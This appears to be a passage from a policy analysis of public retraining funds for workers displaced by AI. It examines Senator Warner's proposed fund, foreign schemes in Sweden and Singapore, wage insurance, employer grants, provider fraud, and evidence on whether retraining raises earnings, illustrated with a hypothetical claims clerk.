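Senator Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund Act, which is before the U.S. Senate, takes a different approach. No worker would have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of their difficulty. The Secretary of Labor would give priority to people who have lost work or may lose it, need help moving into stable employment, and belong to at least one of these groups:

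- people receiving unemployment benefits
- dislocated workers, a category from existing federal training law
- workers whose hours, earnings or opportunities have fallen materially
- recent graduates and entry-level workers facing weaker hiring
- workers in occupations, industries or regions that the Secretary identifies as exposed to AI, other technological change or falling demand
- workers trying to move into fields where demand is high

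The Secretary would identify these groups using indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records, employment trends by occupation, entry-level hiring, employers' reports and exposure to AI. For example, officials might list any highly exposed occupation in which employment had fallen by 10% in two years. Workers would then only have to prove what job they had held, which they could do with a payslip. A graduate who was never hired could also get help.

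The phrase "sole or primary cause" leaves a small loophole. A future Secretary might argue that a test like "contributed importantly" is still allowed, because the trade programme never required trade to be the sole or primary cause either. The bill's stated purpose suggests otherwise, but it would be safer for the bill to say that workers need not prove any cause at all.

A bigger problem is that the six priority groups are so broad. At 4.1% unemployment, about seven million Americans are out of work, and most of them probably fit at least one group. Even if the fund could support 340,000 people a year, it would reach only about one in twenty of them. The bill does not rank the groups, so officials would have to ration places among people who all have priority.

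The thresholds would determine how many people qualify. GAO's 2007 report examined a similar idea for the trade programme, in which three certified petitions from one industry within 180 days would trigger an investigation of the whole industry. If the industry passed, workers in later layoffs there would qualify automatically. With no further test, the rule could have more than doubled the number of eligible workers in the industries with complete data. With a stricter test, such as a rising import share over three years, the increase would have been under 10%. GAO also warned that the rule would cover workers who had lost their jobs for reasons other than trade, such as a move to another part of the country.

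Officials may also lack the data that indicators depend on. Warner's bill would pay states to add job titles, hours and work locations to their wage records, which would make it much easier to see when an occupation is shrinking. Geography is another problem. Hyman and colleagues found rising claims among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, which a statewide average would miss. An indicator that singled out the Bay Area, however, would leave out similar workers in Fresno.

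### Giving every adult an entitlement

A universal scheme needs very little investigation, because the agency doesn't have to decide whether AI affected a person's job. It checks the person's age and residence and credits an account, and the holder chooses an approved course. France's individual training accounts come close to this. People can use the money while they still have a job, which is often the best time to retrain.

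The difficulty is cost, since the $6 billion a year that Warner's fund might receive comes to $30 each for roughly 200 million working-age Americans. A $500 account for each of them would cost $100 billion if everyone spent it, or $5 billion if one person in twenty did so in a given year. But $500 would cover only a twelfth of the clerk's $6,000 course and none of her rent. People with steady jobs could also use it more easily than someone who has just lost their income.

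### The translator

Suppose a translation agency in New York State with 30 employees lays off six of them, including a translator of product manuals, and blames falling demand. Demand has fallen because the agency's clients now translate their manuals with AI and send it only legal contracts, but the agency itself has automated nothing.

With 30 employees, the agency is too small to have to file a layoff notice in New York. A larger agency might leave the notice's automation box empty in good faith, since the technology belongs to its clients. The European fund would not normally cover a layoff of six people.

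If a fund required proof that AI took the translator's job, she and two colleagues could file a petition. An investigator who relied only on the employer would reject it. One who also surveyed customers, as the trade programme did, might find out what had happened if the customers replied and were willing to discuss their use of AI.

The old trade programme would have produced an odder result. Its rules in the U.S. Code cover workers whose firm has acquired competing services from a foreign country, if this contributed importantly to the layoff. While service workers were eligible, the translator could have qualified if her agency had hired translators in Argentina to replace her, but not if she had lost her job because its clients had turned to American software.

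Warner's rule would suit her much better. She could qualify through her unemployment claim, or through her occupation if the Secretary listed it. So could a translator whose agency had lost its clients through bad management, and the fund would not distinguish between them. She would also qualify automatically for a universal account, but it would probably pay for only a short course.

### Missed workers and wasted money

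The cause of a layoff is a poor guide to who needs help. Some people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones within weeks, and some who lose them for other reasons never recover their old wages.

Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, and 400 of them would still lack decent work a year later without help. AI caused 300 of the layoffs, and half of those 300 are among the 400. A fund that requires proof that AI caused the layoff accepts 200 of the 300, of whom 100 need the help. At $17,700 each, it spends $3.5 million, half of it on people who would have found decent work anyway. It misses 300 of the 400 in need. A fund that uses indicators accepts 600 people, of whom 320 need the help. It spends $10.6 million, about $5 million of it on people who would have found decent work anyway, and misses 80 of those in need.

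Using the indicators wastes more money in total but a slightly smaller share of spending. Reaching each person in need costs about $33,000, compared with $35,000 under the rule of proof. The result would change if workers displaced by AI were much worse off than other displaced workers, or if the indicators were badly chosen. Kaymak finds that workers in exposed occupations are taking longer to find jobs. This is a reason to give those occupations priority, which can be done without proving why an employer cut a particular post.

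Indicators therefore seem the better choice for expensive help such as months of income support, perhaps alongside a small universal account for short courses. The waste may also be lower than the example suggests, because few people with a good job offer will turn it down to study for 26 weeks on $450 a week. Officials could reduce the waste further by offering the longest courses only after, say, ten weeks of unemployment, though people who were always going to struggle would lose those ten weeks. Some employment agencies try to avoid the wait by using an algorithm to predict who will struggle, which makes access to help an automated decision too.

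## Spending the money on training, income support and employers

Most of the money in a retraining fund never passes through workers' hands. It goes to colleges, training companies and employers, usually after several public bodies have decided how to divide it. Senator Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund Act, which is before the U.S. Senate, sets out the route in detail. If the claims clerk wanted to take her $6,000 bookkeeping course, the money would reach the college in five steps:

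1. Congress votes to let the Secretary of Labor spend money from the fund.
2. The Secretary decides how much to put into individual training accounts. The bill sets no share for them.
3. The Secretary divides that amount among local areas, the districts that already run federal training programmes. Each receives the same proportion as it does of existing federal training money.
4. The clerk applies to her local area and picks a course from an approved provider.
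5. The local area pays the provider.

The third step could send money to the wrong places. The Secretary can make claims clerks a priority group, but a city whose insurers are suddenly cutting staff still gets only its usual share of the money. The accounts its clerks have priority for may already have run out.

### Individual training accounts

With an individual training account, the worker chooses the course. The clerk knows what interests her and how far she can travel, which an official would have to guess. She knows much less about which courses lead to jobs, and the colleges competing for her $6,000 have a strong incentive to sound confident about that. If she chooses badly, the college still keeps the fee the fund paid, and she loses 26 weeks.

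A fund can shift some of this risk by paying part of the fee only when the student finds work. The college might get $4,000 during the course and $2,000 once the clerk has held a bookkeeping job for three months. The college would then care more about whether its students find and keep jobs, but it would also prefer applicants who look easy to place. Warner's bill does not require payment by results.

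The bill also funds courses through credential grants, which have different rules. The money goes from the Secretary to a state, then to the state's higher education agency, and then to colleges and training providers. The college chooses who gets a place. The priority for displaced workers does not apply, so the clerk would compete with ordinary students and people who have secure jobs.

She would also have to share the cost, since students pay a third of the price when they enrol and another third if they do not finish. For a $9,000 course, each payment is $3,000. The first equals almost seven weeks of income support at $450 a week, and many people who have just lost their pay could not afford it.

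The sponsors presumably want to discourage people from enrolling lightly, but people who leave for good reasons would also owe the second payment. If the clerk got a job offer in week ten, accepting it would cost her $3,000. The bill makes no exception for a new job, an illness or a bad course, though a state agency could write exceptions into its regulations. The college appears to receive its full price whether or not she finishes, so the worker bears a risk that the college is better placed to reduce. The training accounts have no such charge under the bill, so they are a much better deal for someone like the clerk.

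### Courses built with employers

Workers with training accounts have to guess what employers want, whereas the organisers of a sector programme start by asking employers. For example, three hospitals that are short of medical coders might design a course with a community college and agree to interview everyone who completes it. The hospitals and the college choose what to teach, and workers decide only whether to apply.

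Warner's bill would pay for these programmes through states and the local boards that oversee training in each area. To qualify, a partnership needs at least three types of member from a list that includes employers, unions, colleges and economic development agencies. Employers are not compulsory, so a college, a local board and a development agency could qualify without them, which would defeat much of the purpose.

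Local boards must give priority to programmes with certain features, such as a commitment from employers to interview, hire or promote people who finish. A promise to interview commits an employer to very little, so a board that wants jobs for its trainees should ask for more. It could require employers such as hospitals to hire a minimum number of trainees, or to pay part of the training cost and get it back when they hire.

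Sector programmes can also tie workers too closely to a few employers. For example, hospitals may need medical coders when a course begins but have software doing much of the coding a year later. The worker would have a certificate in a shrinking occupation, while the hospitals would have lost only some time. The bill tries to limit this risk by favouring credentials that workers can take to other employers.

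Another danger is that the fund pays for training the hospitals would have provided anyway. The bill requires the fund's money to add to existing spending, including employers' own. This is hard to enforce because nobody can observe what the hospitals would have spent without the grant.

### Income during training

Warner's bill is much vaguer about living costs than about tuition. It directs the Secretary to develop "supportive services", which may include housing, child care, transport and health benefits. It does not guarantee a weekly payment. The Secretary could add one, but the clerk could not count on her $450 when deciding whether to enrol.

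Sweden and Singapore both pay workers a share of their former income while they study. CSN, the Swedish agency for student finance, gives the Swedish terms in its guide for applicants, *Student finance for transition and retraining*. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) sets out the allowance under SkillsFuture, the country's national training programme.

| | Sweden: transition study support | Singapore: mid-career training allowance |
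|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | People aged roughly 27 to 63 who have worked for eight of the past 14 years and one of the past two | Citizens aged 40 and over |
| Full-time study | 80% of former income, up to SEK 5,773 a week before tax | 50% of average income over the past year, with a minimum of S$300 and a maximum of S$3,000 a month |
| Part-time study | In proportion to the hours of study | S$300 a month |
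| Longest period of support | 44 weeks of full-time study, or longer part-time | 24 months in a lifetime |
| Which courses | Those that normally qualify for student aid, if they strengthen the worker's position in the labour market | Approved career-transition courses and full qualifications up to a first degree |

Sweden pays more generously for a shorter time. A Swede who earned SEK 30,000 a month gets 80% of it, while one who earned SEK 50,000 gets about half because payments are capped. Swedish students can also take out a repayable loan of up to SEK 3,540 a week, which would bring the second worker up to around 80%. In Singapore, most people who earned up to S$6,000 a month get half, and those who earned more get a smaller share.

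Singapore also helps with fees. Temasek Polytechnic's *Investing in Yourself* describes a S$4,000 credit that mid-career learners can put towards selected courses. A newer scheme, described in the Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Launch of Workfare Skills Support Level Up*, pays up to S$18,000 a year during full-time training to people aged 30 and over who earn no more than S$3,000 a month. Swedish universities and public adult education charge Swedes no tuition, so the Swedish scheme can concentrate on living costs.

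Both countries restrict the worker's choice of course. Singapore limits workers to courses on a list. In Sweden the worker proposes a course and CSN decides whether the labour market needs it, normally refusing courses that lead to crowded occupations. Most applicants can get free advice from a transition organisation, usually one that employers and unions run together under a collective agreement. The organisation can also send CSN a formal opinion supporting the course. These restrictions protect workers from some bad choices, but they rely on officials predicting demand, which AI makes harder.

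If the clerk lived in Sweden, her eleven years at the insurer would satisfy the work-history test. To qualify in Singapore, she would have to be a citizen and at least 40, or at least 30 if her pay had been low enough for a separate scheme. A graduate who had never found a first job could not get the Swedish support or Singapore's mid-career allowance.

Sweden's experience also suggests that money is not always the main constraint. CSN awards support in the order that applications arrive, until the budget runs out. CSN's *Studiestödet 2025* reports that grants used only about SEK 2 billion of the SEK 4.43 billion available in 2025, even though 20,900 people received support, 68% more than the year before. CSN attributes part of the growth to looser rules and quicker decisions, which allowed more people to begin their courses with the money in place. Sweden's 2026 budget bill allotted SEK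 7.3 billion to the scheme, but CSN requested only SEK 2.42 billion for 2027 in its *Budgetunderlag 2027-2029 Studiestöd* (2026).

The people who use the Swedish scheme are mostly well established. Seven in ten are 40 or older, and average income before studying was SEK 448,900 a year. About 86% study beyond upper-secondary level, and only 0.2% take courses at compulsory-school level. Public-sector workers make up 44% of recipients, although the budget reserves 33% for them. A fund meant to reach people such as warehouse workers who left school at sixteen will probably have to seek them out.

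In 2025 Sweden's CSN ordered 531 people to repay an average of SEK 21,400 each, most often because they had worked more than their study support allowed. The total was about half a percent of what the scheme had paid out. The limit on work stops people from drawing a full wage and a full grant together, but a student who takes extra shifts and forgets to report them can end up with a large bill.

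### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference in pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and it doesn't require a course. If the clerk earned $52,000 at the insurer and takes a job at $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference for two years would pay her $6,000 a year. That totals $12,000, less than the $17,700 for her course and living costs, and she would be earning a wage the whole time.

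The worker chooses the job and bears the rest of the loss. She loses $6,000 a year while the payments last and $12,000 a year afterwards, unless her pay has risen by then. Wage insurance therefore suits a 60-year-old who needs income until retirement better than a 35-year-old who might gain from thirty years in a new occupation. It can also lead people to accept the first offer they get. Some employers may offer less if they know the fund will make up half the difference.

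The payment also does nothing for someone who cannot find a job. Where hiring is slow, it may persuade people to consider lower-paid jobs, but it does not create more jobs.

In *AI Disruption Plan*, a paper for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose federal wage insurance for workers over a certain age who have to take a lower-paid job "due to AI disruption". That condition would bring back the problem of proving that AI was the cause. A simpler rule would compare the worker's old and new pay and ignore the reason for the layoff. Warner's bill would fund wage insurance only in pilot projects.

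### Grants to employers

The cheapest time to help the clerk may be before she loses her job. Her employer, an insurer, already knows what she can do and might be able to move her from simple claims to the complicated ones that the software cannot handle. A grant can pay for her training and part of her wages while she learns. The employer chooses the training and often who gets it.

Singapore offers several grants of this kind. The Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Equipping Workers Throughout Life* lists funding for up to 70% of the cost of redesigning jobs, and a S$10,000 credit that eligible companies can use for similar changes. The Singapore Budget statement describes payroll support for employers who send lower-wage workers on training.

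Under Warner's bill, an employer would apply to a state or local board for a grant and submit a workforce transition plan. The plan has to identify the workers, explain how AI or another technology is changing their jobs, and describe how the employer will put keeping or moving them ahead of layoffs. The employer must also sign a compact with the Secretary of Labor that covers:

- targets for retaining, redeploying or "responsibly transitioning" workers
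- notice to the workers and consultation with them
- pay and benefits for those who move to new roles
- reports on what happens to them
- recovery of the grant if the employer does not meet the requirements

The risk is paying employers to keep people they were never going to dismiss. The bill covers workers whose jobs the employer "expects" AI or a related redesign to affect materially, and almost any employer of office workers could say that about most of them. A board could ask for evidence, such as a budget that already includes the job cuts, but a company can easily draw up a budget with cuts it doesn't intend to make.

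The compact is also weak because the bill sets no minimum target and does not define responsible transitioning. An employer might satisfy it by dismissing workers and paying for a careers adviser. The bill also does not clearly say that missing a target counts as failing the requirements, so the Secretary should put that into each compact, along with the amount to be repaid. The Secretary signs the compact but a state or local board hands over the money, so they would need to agree on who checks the results and who asks for repayment.

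The repayment formula affects an employer's incentive to keep retrained workers. Suppose the insurer receives $120,000 to retrain twelve clerks and promises to keep at least ten of them for a year. If it must return everything for missing the target, it has a strong reason to keep ten, but once it knows it will fail, it has no financial reason to keep the rest. If it instead repays $10,000 for each clerk below ten, each further dismissal costs it another $10,000. That penalty may be too weak, however, if dismissing a clerk saves the insurer $52,000 a year.

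### Vetting training providers

A large new training fund attracts fraud and poor courses. England's Individual Learning Accounts are the standard example. The government launched them in September 2000 to give adults a discount on training, which it paid directly to the provider. Almost any organisation could register, and the government did little to check the quality of the training. Some providers claimed money for training that never took place or for people who did not know they had enrolled. Ministers closed the scheme in November 2001 after learning that fraudsters had obtained large numbers of account details. Britain's National Audit Office later estimated that fraud and abuse might have cost £97 million.

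France's personal training accounts were exposed to a different kind of fraud, in which callers posing as officials persuaded people to hand over their login details, then spent the balances on worthless courses. In December 2022 France banned unsolicited sales pitches for courses funded through these accounts.

Warner's bill would pay providers directly too. This prevents workers from spending training money on something else, but it would not have stopped the English fraud. The bill relies instead on checking providers before paying them. A provider must already be eligible under federal training law. It must tell the local area how many students finish, how many find work and what they earn. It must also show that its courses fit local demand, describe any credential they lead to, and provide information on cost and consumer protection.

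These are the right things to ask about, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them, and the provider supplies the information. A local area could check the claimed results against state wage records, which show whether former students are working and how much they earn. This check takes time, and a new provider has no former students to look up. A sensible approach would be to approve new providers for a small number of students, pay the providers in instalments as students attend, and raise the number only after the first results arrive. Staff could also phone a sample of students to confirm that both the students and the course are real.

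Asking workers to contribute is a further check, since someone who has paid $3,000 will notice if the course isn't taught. This is one argument for the cost share in Warner's credential grants, although a much smaller payment would probably work as well.

Stopping fraud does not ensure that courses are useful. The Online Citizen's *Parliament passes Bill to create new jobs and skills agency* (2026) reports that members of parliament in Singapore, which has long funded courses, raised concerns about training quality and accountability. Singapore then merged its training and employment agencies on July 1, 2026, according to the Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Appointment of Inaugural Board for Skills and Workforce Development Agency*. The government says it will judge the new agency partly by how quickly people find jobs and how much their wages grow. An agency that both funds courses and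 helps people find work should notice sooner when a course does not lead to jobs.

### RAISE US

Some of this work is going ahead in the United States without a public fund. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched the nonprofit RAISE US in June 2026. It started with more than $500 million (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*) and by late October had commitments of over $735 million towards a goal of $1 billion (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce, wins new corporate*). Its main partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation.

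RAISE US plans to test ideas that governments and employers can copy. If it instead spent all $735 million on courses and living costs, at $17,700 a person, it could help about 41,500 people. The ideas listed in Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) are wage insurance, short courses, AI career coaching and incentives for companies to retrain workers rather than lay them off. The first pilots are in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Maryland's plans include a programme to help displaced workers start businesses, according to the governor's office in *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership RAISE US*.

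The main advantage of RAISE US is speed. Raimondo told Boak that she had little hope of bold action by Congress in the next few years and did not think the country could wait. Private donors can also pay for experiments that may fail, which elected officials often find hard to defend.

But the public has little control over the organisation. No legislature decides how much it spends or whom it helps, and workers have no legal right to its support. Allen reports that it does not disclose individual donations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each AI company has given. The Rockefeller Foundation's launch announcement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), names six directors, none of whom is a serving public official or represents a union. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sits on the advisory board.

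The companies paying for RAISE US also have a stake in what it recommends. Boak writes that the group is exploring changes to corporate taxes and other incentives to keep people working, and employers will help design the pilots. The group's Policy Lab, which will study the results and advise governments, takes no corporate money to protect its independence. This is a useful safeguard, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the lab also refuses money from foundations with close ties to AI companies, such as the OpenAI Foundation.

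The participating states still control their own laws and budgets, and could demand more in return for their cooperation. They could require RAISE US to publish the results of every pilot, including the failures, and to let workers appeal if a pilot turns them down. The states cannot make the donors keep paying, so a state that comes to depend on the programme would have to find the money itself if the donations stopped.

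## Checking whether retraining raises earnings

A retraining fund can easily report how many people finished its courses and how many found work afterwards. Neither figure shows whether the courses helped, because some of those people would have found equally good jobs anyway. To measure the effect, evaluators have to estimate what trainees would have earned without the training, usually by following a comparison group of similar people who did not get it.

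Suppose 100 laid-off claims clerks take a bookkeeping course and 70 of them have jobs a year later. If 66 of 100 similar clerks who took no course also have jobs, the course put about four people into work. At $17,700 per clerk, the course cost the fund $1.77 million, or more than $440,000 for each extra person employed. The course might also have raised the pay of the other 66 trained clerks who have jobs, but the fund would also need the comparison group to find that out.

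### Earnings before and after training

Comparing what people earned before and after a course can be just as misleading. Many people sign up just after their earnings have dropped, and their pay would have partly recovered without any help. Economists call this drop the Ashenfelter dip.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined 23 million records from programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main US law that funds retraining. More than 75% of trainees earned more in real terms afterwards, but Jacobs and Canedy warn that much of this may be ordinary recovery. On a broader measure, which combines pay with how routine the new job is, 61% of trainees improved, compared with 58% of participants who got only lighter help, such as careers advice. This measure could be calculated for only about 1% of the records.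 It also leaves out everyone who had no earnings afterwards, so the 61% and 58% figures are probably both too high.

Comparing a long-serving employee's pay before and after retraining can make a good course look bad. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that such workers have detailed knowledge of their employer's products and procedures that is worth less elsewhere. Suppose our claims clerk earned $52,000 at the insurer and could now earn $40,000 without the course or $44,000 with it. If she takes the course, she earns $8,000 a year less than she did at the insurer, even though the course raises her pay by $4,000 a year.

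### The randomised trial

A lottery is the most reliable way to form a comparison group, because motivated people are then equally likely to end up in either group. Mathematica Policy Research's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results of a trial of this kind, which the US government commissioned for its adult and dislocated worker programmes, then run under the Workforce Investment Act. The evaluators picked 28 local areas at random and enrolled more than 35,000 people, mostly in 2012. For the first 15 months, one group could get everything the programmes offered, including money for training. A second could get one-to-one help from staff but no training money, and a third could get only basic services such as job listings. The evaluators surveyed people for 30 months and tracked official earnings records for 36.

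Access to training money did not significantly raise earnings, although 79% of the trainees who had access finished a course. Only about two in five of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in that occupation.

Training may still have raised earnings despite this result. The lottery decided who could get the programmes' money, but others could still pay for courses themselves or find other funding. The share who trained was 50% among those who could get the money and 41% among those who could not. If training had raised each trainee's pay by $4,000 a year, the groups' average earnings would have differed by only about $360, which is hard to detect when individual earnings vary by thousands of dollars. The evaluators call the result on training inconclusive.

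The trial also tested fairly meagre training. Programme budgets were at their lowest in more than a decade, the average training account was worth $3,490, and only about a fifth of the first group received any help with costs such as child care or transport. A fund that pays $6,000 for a course and $450 a week for living costs might raise earnings more, but the gain would have to be much larger to justify the cost.

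Help from staff had a clearer effect. People in the second group earned about $3,300 more than those in the third over three years according to official records, and $7,100 more over 30 months according to the surveys. Yet they received only 27 more minutes of individual help on average, along with more workshops and skills assessments. The extra services cost almost $1,000 a person. A fund should therefore probably hire enough advisers before it buys more courses.

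The evaluators also counted what people lost by studying instead of working. Over 30 months, access to training left dislocated workers about $8,300 worse off on average, after taxes and benefits, while participants in the adult programme were about $500 better off. Most of the quarterly earnings differences behind the dislocated workers' loss were not statistically significant, so the size of that loss is uncertain. But it makes sense that dislocated workers fared worse, since people who have recently held steady jobs probably have more pay to give up.

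### Two findings on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Evaluators have reached opposite conclusions about Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers whose layoffs the government had certified as trade-related. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarised an evaluation that Mathematica had worked on. The researchers matched participants with people who had claimed unemployment benefits but not joined the programme, using characteristics such as earnings before the layoff. They followed both groups for four years and found little benefit from the programme.

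Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found large gains by using a chance difference in how petitions were handled. The Department of Labor assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved more petitions than others, so two groups of workers from the same industry could have different chances of getting help. If the workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators later earned more, the programme is the likely reason.

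Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who used the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but ten years later their total earnings were about $50,000 higher than those of similar workers who had not retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from spending more time in work. In the areas with the highest unemployment, the programme also made people much more likely to change industry or move to another area.

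By the tenth year, the annual gain had shrunk to zero. Hyman suggests that the skills went out of date, and part of the evidence is that the gain faded only in states where training was short. The programme was also expensive, with up to two years of training at about $10,000 a year and extended unemployment benefits of about $15,000 a year. Hyman estimates a return of 0% to 9.1% a year, so at the low end the programme only just recovered its costs.

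Several things could explain the disagreement. The workers in the Mathematica evaluation lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Some trained for two or three years and then looked for work in a deep recession, while people who skipped training could find jobs before the recession began. The four-year follow-up also left little time for the gains to outweigh the pay lost during training. Finally, matching can only adjust for differences that researchers can observe, and earnings records don't show whether someone signed up for two years of training because they had already concluded that there was no work.

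Hyman's method deals better with hidden differences, and the longer follow-up is a big advantage. But the method measures the effect only for borderline cases, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse. It also measures only the combined effect of training and long unemployment benefits. Hyman argues that the lasting gains came from the training, but a fund that offered courses without the income support might not get the same result.

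### Training for particular industries

The best results from randomised trials come from programmes that train people for a specific industry. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg reviewed several of these trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). The programmes trained low-wage workers for fields such as health care and information technology, and helped with problems that might make them drop out. They produced lasting earnings gains of more than 10%, largely by getting people into better-paid jobs.

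These programmes screened applicants before the lottery. The comparison is still fair because both groups passed the same screening, but it doesn't show how retraining would affect the people who were turned away. A public fund that has to accept everyone who qualifies would probably produce smaller gains.

Employers' involvement also seems to matter in ordinary public programmes. Jacobs and Canedy found that 71% of apprentices improved on a measure of pay and routine work, compared with 59% of people in standard occupational courses. However, apprentices already have an employer, so some of the difference probably reflects who gets chosen.

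Results also depend on when evaluators measure them. Card, Kluve and Weber pooled 97 evaluations in their first meta-analysis and concluded that training programmes have positive effects in the medium term, although "in the short term they often appear ineffective". This is what one would expect if people lose earnings while they study. An official who judges a new fund after a year will therefore probably be too pessimistic. The same researchers' 2018 meta-analysis, *What Works?*, covers more than 200 evaluations and suggests that programmes to help people into work do better when the job market is weak.

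### Wage insurance

Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who take a lower-paid job, has less evidence behind it, but the existing evidence looks good. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive) studied the version within Trade Adjustment Assistance, which was open only to workers aged 50 and over, by comparing workers just above and just below that age. A 49-year-old and a 50-year-old who lose jobs at the same factory have similar prospects, so a sudden jump in outcomes at 50 probably comes from the insurance.

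Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) reports that workers eligible for wage insurance were more likely to have a job in the first two years after being laid off. They also earned more in total over the long term, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The researchers calculate that the scheme paid for itself, since people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw fewer benefits.

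However, this result applies to people aged about 50, and a 30-year-old might respond differently. The gain may also be smaller when employers are slow to hire.

### Workers exposed to AI

The best-known study of retraining for workers whose jobs AI could affect is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025). They used records from the same federal programmes as Jacobs and Canedy, and matched trainees from 108,215 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. Each pair came from the same broad occupation and left the programme in the same year.

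In the first three quarters after leaving training, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned $1,466 more per quarter than matched workers, and trainees from less exposed occupations earned $1,945 more, both in 2010 dollars. The occupation people trained for mattered more than the one they came from. Those who trained for less exposed work gained $2,272 a quarter, while those who trained for exposed work gained $1,039.

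In a revised version of the paper that extends the data to 2024, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues report that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute the rise mainly to people moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to new courses in skills that complement AI.

These gains are far larger than any in the randomised trial, and they may be too high because caseworkers decide who gets training and may favour people who seem likely to succeed. The researchers reply that the two groups had almost the same earnings beforehand, and that differences between caseworkers make the selection partly random. This reduces the concern, but the groups were not identical, since 30% of the trainees from exposed occupations already had some work when they joined, compared with 20% of their matches.

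A more serious problem is that the study compares earnings only after people leave the programme. Trainees from exposed occupations stayed for about five quarters on average and their matches for about three. If the matches spent the extra 1.9 quarters earning what the trainees used to earn, they gained a lead of about $20,800. Earning $1,466 more a quarter than their matches, the trainees would need three and a half years to catch up. The true lead is probably smaller, since some trainees worked while studying and some of their matches were still unemployed.

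The effect of retraining on earnings may also depend on the job market. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found the largest gains when employers were short of staff, and suggest that firms then become willing to hire people whose main qualification is a recent course. Card, Kluve and Weber's meta-analysis found the opposite pattern. One explanation is that employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work, so a certificate helps an applicant stand out. Nobody has settled which effect is stronger. If AI causes a long hiring slump, it would be unwise to budget for the $3,000 gains of 2022–2024.

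Averages may also hide the people most at risk. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimate that 6.1 million Americans work in occupations that are highly exposed to AI and whose workers would struggle to adapt. A book-chapter version of the study puts the number at 3.3 million. Both versions find that these people mostly hold clerical and administrative jobs, like our claims clerk.

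### If AI takes over the new job too

One objection to retraining is that AI may automate the jobs people train for. The clerk could finish her course and find that software now does most bookkeeping.

Some evidence supports this worry. Jacobs and Canedy found that 45% of participants returned to their previous industry and 27% to the same occupation. Truck driving, which engineers are also trying to automate, was the most common job after formal training, at 16% of trainees. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that many paralegals moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk, the job our clerk has just lost. Their index still counts this as successful retraining, because the paralegals earned more and did work that was more exposed to AI.

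Since people who aimed for less exposed work gained about twice as much, a fund could respond by steering applicants towards jobs like nursing and away from jobs like data entry. This is sensible, but part of the difference may come from the kind of people who choose each course. The less exposed jobs also often require longer training, and not every clerk wants to be a nurse or would be good at it. And if a fund sent hundreds of thousands of people into the same few occupations, wages there could fall. The evaluations provide little evidence on this because they mostly compare individuals. If a trainee gets a job that an untrained applicant would otherwise have had, that counts as a gain even though no more people are working.

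Another reply is that, as Manning and Aguirre stress, only some of the changes AI brings will lead to job losses. A bookkeeper whose software handles the routine entries may spend more time advising clients. But the data on retraining end in 2024, and AI can do much more office work now than it could then, so past success in occupations exposed to AI is weak evidence about the next few years.

The strongest reply is that a course only has to pay for itself before the job it leads to disappears, rather than prepare someone for life. If AI eventually took over nearly all jobs, no choice of course would help for long, and governments would have to support people's incomes directly. Jacobs and Canedy raise the possibility of such support for workers whom retraining does not suit.

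### When the clerk's course would pay for itself

The clerk's course costs $6,000 and takes 26 weeks. Suppose she could otherwise get a job at $40,000 a year, and the course delays her return to work by 26 weeks. She gives up $20,000 in pay, so the course costs society $26,000 in total. The $450 a week that the fund pays her doesn't add to that cost, because it only moves money from taxpayers to her.

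The time it takes to recover $26,000 depends on which estimate is used. The gains in the table are higher than the original figures because prices have risen by about half since 2010. The last row uses the most favourable late result from the randomised trial, a difference of $199 a quarter between people with and without access to training money. The evaluators suggest that taking a course could have about three times that effect, but they also describe the difference between the two groups as close to zero.

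| Estimate | Gain per quarter in 2026 dollars | Time to recover $26,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyman, Lahey and colleagues: people training for less exposed work | $3,400 | Just under 2 years |
| Hyman, Lahey and colleagues: people from exposed occupations, whatever they train for | $2,200 | About 3 years |
| Hyman, Lahey and colleagues: people training for exposed work | $1,560 | Just over 4 years |
| Mathematica Policy Research: most favourable late quarter, tripled | $870 | About 7.5 years |

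Bookkeeping is desk work that AI can increasingly do, so $1,560 is probably the right figure for the clerk. If software takes over her new job after two years, she will have gained about $12,500, less than half the cost of the course. If she keeps the job but the gain shrinks steadily to nothing over ten years, as it did under Trade Adjustment Assistance, it takes about six years for the course to pay for itself.

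The clerk herself would break even much sooner. Ignoring tax, she gives up $20,000 in pay and receives $11,700 from the fund, so she loses $8,300 and recovers it in about 16 months. The course could therefore be worth taking for her even if it is a poor use of public money.

The result also depends heavily on how easily she could find work without the course. If nobody would have hired her during those 26 weeks, she gives up no pay by studying, and the cost to society falls to the $6,000 for tuition. Even at $1,560 a quarter, the course would then pay for itself in about a year. If AI mainly makes it harder to find new jobs, as Kaymak's findings suggest, retraining could be a better investment than it was for workers who could have gone straight back to work.

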